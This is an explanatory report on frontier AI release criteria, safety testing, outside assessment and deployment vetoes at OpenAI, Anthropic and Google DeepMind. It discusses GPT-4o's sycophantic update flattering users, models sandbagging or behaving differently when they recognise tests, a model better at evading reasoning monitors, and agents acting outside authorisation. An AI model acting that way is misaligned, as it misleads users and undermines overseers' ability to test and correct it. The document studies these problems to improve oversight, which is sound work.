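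Once a model crosses a threshold, release criteria must define how much protection is enough. For a model at the High cyber level, OpenAI requires three kinds of protection, each meeting a "High standard": security controls against theft, safeguards against misuse before external deployment, and safeguards against the model's own misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal deployment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the general direction of the misuse safeguards but finds it very unclear what level of assurance would suffice.

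Anthropic uses its existing protections as a minimum standard. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, it promises filters at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers. It can check this by attacking the old and new filters in the same way. But matching the old filters may not be enough for a much more capable model. Anthropic therefore also recommends a higher standard for the whole industry, which requires a strong argument that using or stealing the model will not make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but doesn't guarantee it.

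Google DeepMind asks whether the risk that remains with safeguards in place is at an "acceptable level". Its staff consider how often the model refuses dangerous requests, how hard the safeguards are to get around, how many people will have access, and how often people have attempted that kind of misuse before. They may also consider the protections on rival models. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't set a number for any of these factors.

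Google DeepMind recommends security levels for the model's weights, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. For the cyber threshold, it recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It acknowledges that state attackers might also want such a model, but argues that stronger security is probably not worth the harm to innovation, because defenders could automate their work too and society could adapt after a theft. A reader who expects defenders to adapt slowly would weigh this differently and set the level higher.

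The executives and councils that decide on releases also judge whether the safeguards are good enough, while OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models. In each case, the people who accept the evidence work for the developer. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the company's policy, including its thresholds, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At Google DeepMind, corporate governance bodies review updates to the framework.

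### Measuring the automation of AI research

A release criterion can be hard to measure even when it contains a number, as with the thresholds for automated AI research. Developers worry that models could speed up the creation of better models, which would then speed up development further, until new dangers appeared faster than anyone could test for them.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, there are two ways to cross this threshold. The first is that models could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration," which Anthropic defines as a doubling of the rate of progress in AI capabilities that is plausibly due in large part to automated research.

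Doubling the rate of progress squares the yearly increase in effective scale, because each year multiplies the result of the last. Suppose that in an ordinary year a developer uses three times as much computing power as the year before and makes its methods three times as efficient, for a 9-fold increase in effective scale. At double the rate, it would fit two such years into one, and the increase would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress, because researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for the same computers to run their experiments.

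The difference is also harder to see early on. After three months, the ordinary rate would have produced a 1.7-fold increase and the doubled rate a 3-fold one. Anthropic can't measure effective scale directly, so it has to infer these figures from test scores and from estimates of how much its methods have improved. It must also compare the result with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Finally, it must judge how much of the acceleration came from automation and how much from extra staff, computers or general productivity.

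Anthropic revised its definition of the threshold in April and July 2026. In April it changed how it applied the threshold to better reflect its intentions. The July revision addressed a harder case, in which progress would have slowed to a 3-fold increase a year, but automated research keeps it at 9-fold. AI has then doubled the exponential growth rate, yet the overall trend looks normal. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the slowdown from other causes might continue to cancel out the help from AI. It wrote that the threshold was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

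The July decision is reasonable if the main danger is a sudden acceleration. It is less reassuring to anyone worried about how much of the research people still understand, since much of the work could be automated while the trend stays steady. The definition also affects oversight, because Anthropic must have an outside expert review the full Risk Report if a model crosses this threshold and the company removes important information from the public version. The Trust can request a review anyway, but the automatic requirement depends on Anthropic's own estimate of a quantity it finds difficult to measure.

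OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar thresholds, but they put the line in different places.

| | Faster progress | Automated researchers |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, Critical level (April 2025)** | A new generation of model in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A superhuman research-scientist agent |
| **Anthropic (July 2026)** | Twice the rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automation | Models that can replace all its research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost |
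| **Google DeepMind (April 2026)** | Progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" through use of the model | A model that can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly the same cost |

OpenAI's first condition amounts to a fivefold rate of progress. On Anthropic's illustrative scale, a year at that rate would mean an increase of about 59,000-fold (9⁵), although the two companies don't measure progress the same way. Google DeepMind's word "substantially" avoids false precision, but outsiders can't check whether the company has applied it correctly.

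### Fixed tests and reasoned arguments

A developer can choose its tests and pass marks in advance, or it can ask staff to argue from all the evidence that a model is safe enough. Anthropic moved towards the second approach in October 2024, when it stopped using evaluations specified in advance and began to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each capability threshold. It gave two main reasons. Predefined tests could miss new risks or give false alarms about a model that was still well short of real danger. Its most accurate tests also changed so often that it was impractical to have the board approve them in advance.

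The same revision removed several other numbers, including the 1% of computing power Anthropic had used for elicitation and the sixfold safety buffer it had kept between current models and a threshold. Anthropic concluded that the science was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. It also lengthened the maximum interval between full assessments from three months of accumulated improvements to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to run frequent tests instead of better ones.

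Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy defined safety levels by listing specific safeguards. In 2026 Anthropic dropped this approach for future models because it considers such lists "overly rigid". The company now describes what a developer should have to argue about its safeguards and which attackers the argument should cover.

If Heron's developer requires the filter to block at least 99% of 2,000 reworded requests and it blocks 97.5%, Heron clearly fails. Without that rule, staff could argue that the 50 answers that got through contained nothing useful, and that account monitoring would catch anyone who asked repeatedly. They might be right, in which case the fixed rule would have delayed a safe model. But the people assessing this argument know that the chief executive wants to release Heron on 1 March, and they have no agreed threshold for refusing release.

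Anthropic partly accepts this objection, noting that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment. In the long run it wants third parties to judge which arguments are adequate, but until then its own executives decide. Google DeepMind also acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

Fixed tests need judgement too, since someone had to choose the 2,000 requests and the 99%. The advantage is that they chose before knowing whether Heron would pass. A developer can also rewrite a fixed rule, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it excluded attacks by sophisticated insiders from one of its security standards. Anthropic gave its reasons in a public list of changes, so outsiders could see what it had relaxed. If reviewers become easier to persuade, there may be no similar record.

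Developers can combine fixed tests with safety arguments, using the tests as tripwires and requiring an argument even when the model passes them. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines move in this direction by combining safety arguments for training runs with specific thresholds that would block a run. OpenAI acknowledges that these arguments are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

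OpenAI has since proposed a common measure for capability thresholds across companies. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company suggested using perplexity, which it called its closest approximation to a model's IQ, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower number is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options.

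A metric that every developer could calculate would help, but perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, has serious limitations. The Greek site InfoCom (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values, which come from the company's internal code. Perplexity also doesn't show whether a model will stay within its instructions.

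### Setting a pass mark for behaviour

A model can have a dangerous ability and never use it without permission. Behavioural criteria therefore concern how often a model does something, whereas a test of ability may need only one convincing success. Behavioural criteria have become more important as models work for longer without supervision. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when the model needed more time to meet the company's standards.

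Suppose the developer also wants Heron to repair software as an agent, and requires that it act outside its authorisation in fewer than one run in 1,000. The developer must first define a violation. Using a password it finds to change another team's code is clearly a violation, but people may disagree about whether only reading that code is one. Instructions can also conflict, as they did when OpenAI told a model to post results only to Slack and the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub. The criterion must state whose instructions take priority, or two testers could score the same run differently.

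The testers run Heron 3,000 times and find no violations. If the runs are independent and the true rate of violations is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 0.1%, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the testers can say with 95% confidence that Heron's rate is below about 0.1%. When there are no violations, dividing three by the number of runs approximates this upper limit.

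This gate is good at stopping bad models but also stops many acceptable ones. If Heron's true rate is 0.05%, half the permitted maximum, it has only about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a violation. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a rate of about one violation in 28,500 runs. Failing this gate is therefore weak evidence that a model is over the limit, although the violation may still be worth investigating.

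The developer can make the gate fairer without making it more lenient on bad models, by running more tests and allowing a few violations.

| Runs | Violations allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 74% | 22% | 5% |
| 10,500 | 5 | over 99% | 57% | 5% |
| 17,000 | 10 | over 99% | 76% | 5% |

With 17,000 runs, a model at half the limit passes about three times in four and a model at the limit still passes only one time in 20, but this requires nearly six times as much testing. The developer may also find it awkward to explain why it released a model after ten violations, even though this evidence is as strong as 3,000 runs without any. For the worst violations, it could keep allowing none and accept that it will sometimes delay a good model. It should fix the number of runs beforehand, because testing the same model again until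 it passes makes the 95% figure meaningless. Repeated testing after retraining causes a similar problem.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If the testers give Heron 300 tasks and repeat each one ten times, all ten runs of a task may give the same result. In the worst case, the testers have 300 independent results instead of 3,000, and can conclude only that the rate is below about 1%. The tasks must also resemble real work, because testers can't learn what Heron does with a stray password if it never comes across one.

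Even a sound result has to be considered alongside how much people will use the model. A model that acts without authorisation once in every 1,000 runs would do so 1,000 times a day if it completed a million runs a day. That might be tolerable if the model usually reads the wrong file and monitors catch the other violations, but it would not be if each violation were an attack on another company.

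### When models recognise the test

The statistics are unreliable if a model behaves differently during testing. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Suppose Heron recognises 80% of its 3,000 runs as tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 600 runs show how it behaves when it believes the work is real, and if all 600 are clean, testers can conclude only that its rate of misbehaviour in such runs is below about 0.5%. If it recognises every run as a test, adding more runs tells the testers nothing about its behaviour elsewhere. Testers usually don't know which of these cases applies.

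In 2026, developers' rules addressed the risk that models could recognise tests and change their behaviour. The Indian Express reported that, under OpenAI's September guidelines, developers should track whether models recognise tests and set thresholds at which this would block a run. Anthropic said it could not guarantee it would always meet its recommended standard on misaligned models, partly because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It also wants its outside reviewers to understand how evaluations can mislead. These precautions don't establish how often current models recognise a test or change their behaviour when they do.

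One way to check whether a model recognises a test is to read its written reasoning, where it may remark that a task looks artificial. OpenAI calls a model more "monitorable" if monitors can reliably detect misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions, and has proposed that the first shared capability threshold should prioritise this quality. Its guidelines also call for hiding the reasoning from the automated graders used in training, because a model could otherwise learn to write reasoning that earns a high score while it continues to cheat. Even with this precaution, a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it, so a lack of such remarks is weak evidence that it didn't. GPT-6.2 Astra was found to be better than its predecessor at evading some monitoring of its reasoning, which adds to this concern.

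Evaluation awareness can also distort tests of ability, because a model might deliberately do badly ("sandbagging") and so appear to be below a capability threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, testers can either find an elicitation method that overcomes the sandbagging or assume the highest plausible score. If a model scores 40% and they think it could be hiding up to 20 points, they would treat it as a model that scores 60%. This is a sensible precaution, but it depends on an estimate of how much ability the model could be hiding.

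Tests also lose their value when models become too good at them. If a model fails most exercises in a demanding and well-run test, testers can argue that it lacks the dangerous ability. Once it solves nearly all of them, the test is saturated and can no longer show how much more the model could do. Tests of behaviour can saturate too. If every recent model has passed the same 3,000 runs, and engineers have trained the new one on similar tasks, another perfect result adds little evidence about how the new model will behave.

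A developer can respond by writing harder tests, which takes time, or by treating the model as dangerous until it has better evidence. OpenAI first announced that Astra *might* be Critical and reached its conclusion only after running additional evaluations. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, from October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote that AI progress had outpaced several practices for managing its risks, and that the risks now emerged earlier, during development. For AI research, Google DeepMind already looks beyond test scores and may judge how close a model is to the threshold by how much the company's own researchers have sped up.

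## How the evidence is gathered and reviewed

The people who decide on a release read a file that other employees have compiled, and seldom run the tests themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes two assessments that internal teams carry out under a typical safety framework, one of the model's abilities and one of the safeguards.

### From scores to a finding at OpenAI

OpenAI's evidence-gathering begins with automated tests that require few enough resources to run on every model the Preparedness Framework covers. For each test, staff choose in advance an "indicative threshold", a score that suggests the model may have reached a dangerous level. They run the tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

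The scores go into the Capabilities Report, which the Safety Advisory Group uses to decide whether Heron has crossed a capability threshold or needs a deep dive. If every score is below its indicative threshold, the group may clear the model without further work. A score above the threshold does not bind the group, which considers all the evidence, including how sound the test was. It could decide, for instance, that Heron did well only because the answers had leaked into its training data.

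If the group finds that Heron has High capability in biology, staff write the Safeguards Report. For each safeguard, they choose a way to measure it and a minimum result, and they must also list the notable limitations of their evidence. OpenAI suggests they might claim that malicious users cannot get the model to help, that monitors will stop such users before they do much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. Heron's failure on reworded requests undermines the first claim. Staff can repair the filter or rely more on monitoring. If they choose monitoring, they need evidence that it works, such as a trial of how quickly the monitors catch somebody who keeps asking.

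Much of the evidence in a Safeguards Report may come from earlier releases, because OpenAI expects most releases to reuse existing safeguards and need little new stress-testing. This saves a lot of work, but a filter that withstood attacks with a weaker model may not withstand them with Heron, which could help an attacker think of better ways to reword a request.

OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the advisory group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. If Altman released a model against the group's advice, directors could therefore find out what that advice was. For major releases, the company also publishes its reasons for going ahead, though it may redact or summarise them.

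### Anthropic's critics and its calendar

At Anthropic, internal experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. The company then asks other employees, and usually trusted outsiders, to look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report and this criticism. After they make their decision, they pass the internal criticism on to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If a colleague objects that the testers tried Heron's filter only in English, and the drafters disagree, the trustees can still read the objection. OpenAI's advisory group may ask for an independent expert's opinion on the evidence, but it doesn't have to.

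Until July 2026, Anthropic promised the unredacted final report to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises that version to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted one to all staff with regular clearance. The company said that, as it grew, some information was too sensitive to share so widely. The change means fewer employees can compare the full text with the public version and object if something important was left out.

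Anthropic can release a model before publishing a Risk Report that covers it. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and each covers its models as of a date up to 30 days earlier. If Anthropic released a model the day after that date, a full report on it could be about seven months away, because the current report could take up to a month to come out and the next up to six months more. The company must publish a separate analysis sooner if the model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed in public.

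| Document | When it appears |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Capabilities Report and, if needed, Safeguards Report | Before release |
| System card | With the release |
| Anthropic's analysis of a significantly more capable public model | With the release |
| Anthropic's analysis of a significantly riskier internal model | Within 30 days of Anthropic judging it riskier |
| Anthropic's full Risk Report | Every three to six months, so sometimes after a release |
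| Outside review of a Risk Report | About 30 days after the reviewer receives it, usually after executives have approved it |

For internal models, the 30 days start when Anthropic judges that a model poses greater risks, not when staff start using it. If the company is slow to make that judgement, the public analysis comes later too. The next Risk Report must discuss whether such decisions still appear reasonable. This review may improve later decisions, but it can't prevent harm from a model that employees have already been using for months.

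Even when a Risk Report is late, the Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve the deployment based on Anthropic's risk assessments. About once a year, the company also pays an outside party to check whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

### The GPT-4o update that tested well

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, is unusually frank about how a bad model got through a review.

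OpenAI had several kinds of evidence before the launch. Its offline evaluations, in which staff run a fixed set of prompts through the model, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, which compared the reactions of a small number of users who received the new version with those of other users. The company also had experienced employees talk to the model at length, a step it called a "vibe check". Some reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it.

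The numbers were favourable but some testers were uneasy, so OpenAI then had to decide whether to launch the update. It did so because the users who had tried the update liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The numbers were less reassuring than they looked, because the training and the A/B tests relied on similar evidence. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A model trained to please users will tend to do well on a test of whether users are pleased. The expert testers judged the model on a different basis, which was a reason to take their vague complaint more seriously than one more unfavourable score.

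OpenAI responded by promising to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality, even when these can't be measured precisely and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users volunteer to try a model early. The new rules allow reviewers to stop a launch over a tester's hunch but don't specify how strong it must be, which matters because a cautious tester will have a hunch that something is wrong with most models.

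OpenAI had published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework ten days before the update. Flattery is not one of the dangers the framework tracks, so the advisory group's file on GPT-4o could have been complete without mentioning it.

### Days instead of months

Two weeks before the GPT-4o update, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Its sources were people inside and outside the company who were familiar with the testing. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and one said that they found some dangerous abilities only after two months. Some testers of the newer model o3 had less than a week.

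OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. In its new framework, released a few days later, OpenAI similarly argued that because it was releasing models more often, it needed tests that could keep up, with periodic deep dives to check that the automated results were still valid.

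Automation can shorten some of the work. If a computer can run 5,000 practice attacks overnight, nobody needs to spend a month on them. But somebody must think of the attacks first, and the GPT-4 tester's example concerned abilities that people found only after long use. Automated tests would not have helped with GPT-4o's flattery either, since nobody had written one for it. OpenAI's reply is therefore convincing for dangers it already knows how to measure, but much less so for new ones. The time a deep dive takes depends on people and laboratories, so a tight launch date threatens deep dives more than any other part of a review.

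Outside investigators have run into the same problem. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong and overconfident. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but this criticism comes from the investigators.

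### What outside testers may see and publish

Employees who test their own company's model may have the same blind spots as the colleagues who built it, and they may feel pressure because they know when management wants to launch. Outside testers can help with both problems if the company gives them enough access and lets them publish what they find. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI decides whether a release warrants outside testing.

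OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives several examples of outside testing and review. For GPT-5, outside laboratories ran their own tests of dangerous abilities, and some could read the model's raw reasoning. Biology specialists tried their own scenarios and judged how much the model would help a novice. For gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI tuned a version to be as dangerous as possible. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this, so outside reviewers assessed the method instead. OpenAI changed parts of the method in response, and published the reviewers' suggestions along with its reasons for rejecting some of them.

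The contract excerpts that OpenAI released with that post required testers to get its written approval before publishing anything. They defined confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models, the testers' own work and the terms of the contract. OpenAI said that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depended on the results. Even so, a reader who saw no criticism in a tester's report could not tell whether the tester had found nothing to criticize or OpenAI had withheld approval.

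METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, got much deeper access in a pilot from 21 July to 11 August 2026. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, in The Straits Times, reports that each sent one researcher, who could examine OpenAI's internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so.

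Timing also limits outside tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model comes too late to catch incidents like the Hugging Face attack. Some risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs, and an outsider who receives a finished model a week before launch cannot examine those procedures. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed each participating company as a whole, independently of any product launch. The companies shared their most capable internal models and information about how they used and monitored AI, but kept the right to approve which non-public information METR disclosed.

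#### Anthropic's rules for reviewers

Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers put more emphasis on independence. The reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and their superiors may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also may not have close personal relationships with anyone at the company. Anthropic also wants to avoid teams whose income and reputation depend entirely on continued work for AI developers, because they would have a reason to write what the developers want to read. The Trust must approve the choice of reviewer.

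Within a week of submitting the Risk Report to the board and the Trust, Anthropic gives it to the reviewers, redacting only what the law or the protection of its legal rights requires. Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. The reviewers must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They also assess whether the redactions were justified and whether the missing passages matter to their disagreements with the company. This addresses the main weakness of OpenAI's 2025 contracts.

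Under Anthropic's rules, outside reviewers judge a document that the company's staff wrote. They can spot a poor argument and ask questions, but they may have no way to discover a failed test that the drafters left out. Anthropic requires these reviews only in limited cases and describes the practice as an experiment. It would like reviewers to finish before the board and the Trust consider a report, but doesn't yet require this. For now, an ordinary outside review can more easily embarrass the two executives who approved a report than persuade them to change their decision.

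### OpenAI's November agreements and Altman's pledge

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company and examine its systems directly, which could reveal what a written report omits. In September 2026, after Anthropic promised to admit such evaluators, Altman pledged that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". Later that month, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors, including that it should have time to fix problems before assessors published them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

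OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company linked its agreements with them to its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, monitoring systems, and staff chosen by OpenAI |
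| **METR** | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run |
| **Transluce** | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | A handful of models, selected tests and their results, and safety case documents |
| **Goodfire** | The inner workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |

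Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its announcement, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information from them for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI can also remove confidential evidence from Apollo's two public reports, though again not merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

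Apollo has less freedom to publish what employees tell it. Under terms quoted by thezvi, it must either establish a fact independently or obtain a formal attestation from OpenAI. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that a monitor had been switched off, Apollo would need logs showing this or a statement from the company. If OpenAI declined to give one, Apollo could report the refusal but not what the engineer had said.

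Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out the terms for embedding its staff at OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The staff start in early December and stay for six weeks. OpenAI approves each of them and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will report which requests OpenAI granted or refused. Transluce accepts no payment beyond the cost of computing and equipment. OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

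Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee and can also take disputes about access or redactions to it. Since the committee otherwise relies heavily on what executives tell it, this direct reporting may be the most useful term in the agreement. The right to explain restrictions publicly is another improvement on both the 2025 contracts and the summer pilot.

Critics still regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers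 OpenAI dismissed, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. His dismissal gives him a grievance, but he also knows the subject well because he had been the technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

The assessments are also narrow. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would cover less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed in October. Mother Jones noted that METR had written then that outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's. thezvi welcomes all four projects but says none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. He also thinks Goodfire's project looks like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. He mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more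 than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

Boise State Public Radio also reported OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said assessors would get deep access to the tools and models most important for the claims they were checking.

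That may be enough for the questions OpenAI has agreed to, but it is not what Altman promised. Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. The difference matters most for problems that nobody has thought to ask about. In May 2026, for example, an OpenAI team noticed the agents' message board. An outsider who could read internal messages and talk to anyone might have asked more questions about it, while an assessor limited to one training run would probably never have heard of it.

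Transluce's first findings cannot inform any release before mid-January 2027. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow those findings with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. OpenAI plans to wait until then to give Transluce information on how test results influence its decisions to release a model.

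## What veto power over deployment means in practice

Transluce can send its findings directly to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, but those findings will delay a model only if the committee can act on them. A written veto doesn't guarantee that it can. Suppose Heron's developer has a safety committee with a veto over releases, and the chief executive still wants to launch on 1 March with the leaky filter. He could call Heron a minor update so that the committee never reviews it. He could submit it with a summary that omits the filter results, or replace the member most likely to object. If the committee is still asking questions on 1 March, he could treat the lack of a decision as approval. He could also ignore a clear refusal if he expects nobody outside the company to hear of it.

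A working veto has to close all of these routes:

- Every important release goes to the body before it happens.
- The body gets full information, early enough to use it.
- The people it can stop cannot dismiss its members.
- No approval means no release.
- Nobody can override the body, or at least nobody can do so secretly.

Most of the evidence on how veto arrangements fail comes from OpenAI, because several of its former executives and directors testified under oath in spring 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The lawsuit exposed problems of a kind that other developers can keep private, so the longer list of known failures at OpenAI is poor evidence that its reviews were worse.

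### Getting a model past the Deployment Safety Board

Before it had a Preparedness Framework, OpenAI shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its most important investor, to review major models before public release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on some Bing users in India. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) reports that Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft did this before the board had evaluated the model. She didn't think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to set a strong precedent before the technology became more powerful, with safety processes that people knew were "being followed reliably".

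Microsoft changed its account of the test. When *The New York Times* reported on it in June 2024, a spokesman denied that the company had used GPT-4 in India. Microsoft later acknowledged that a small test had included results from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand, but said the board approved it afterwards. That approval may mean the test was harmless, but it came too late for the board to prevent the test.

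Microsoft's engineers could evidently connect the model to Bing without going through the board, so the board depended on somebody remembering, or choosing, to ask. A technical lock, which OpenAI already has for research jobs that use agents, would be more reliable. If the systems that serve a model to the public also required the reviewers' authorisation, nobody could accidentally launch a model without it.

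The evidence about a second model is weaker. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. When asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), which cites an account in The Verge. Her testimony is good evidence that Altman made the statement and that she thought it was false. It does not show whether he meant to mislead her or had misunderstood the lawyers.

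Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, apparently the same model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to Piedmont Exedra, Molo put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert witness for Musk. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Molo had asked him to assume those facts, so his answer is not evidence that Altman did these things.

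Altman did not give the jury a detailed rebuttal on his honesty. He mostly asked Molo to direct him to specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of the accusations (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*). The jury rejected Musk's suit that month (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). But the suit was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, and the jury could reject it without deciding who was right about one model's review. Murati runs a competing company, which is a reason for caution about her account, but she wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023 and pressed the directors to justify removing him (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*).

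A company can also avoid a review through how it classifies a product. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. That was a decision about publication, and it doesn't show that the model skipped internal review. But whoever decides which models count as frontier models also decides how much the reviewers see. OpenAI's framework now sends unclear cases to the Safety Advisory Group. This is better than leaving them to the team that wants to launch, but only if that team recognises that its case is unclear.

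A veto that applied only to new models might not have covered ChatGPT, the most consequential launch in OpenAI's history, because ChatGPT was largely a new way of using technology that the company already offered to developers. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about ChatGPT being released without any communication to the board, Khaleej Times reported. Zilis isn't a neutral witness, since she works for Elon Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him.

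### What the reviewers hear, and when

The Deployment Safety Board also features in a dispute about what OpenAI's directors knew. Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes a meeting in the winter of 2022 at which Altman said that the joint safety board had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one. This account is a journalist's reconstruction and not a court's finding. If it is accurate, the approval process left a record that a sceptical director could check, and the directors would have believed something false if Toner hadn't asked.

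Toner's colleague McCauley, who served on the board from 2018 to 2023, testified that the nonprofit structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed. By late 2023, she said, the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". A board in that position can't use a veto sensibly, because it must either refuse everything the chief executive proposes, which would soon be intolerable, or approve releases based on information it doesn't believe. The directors eventually tried to replace the chief executive.

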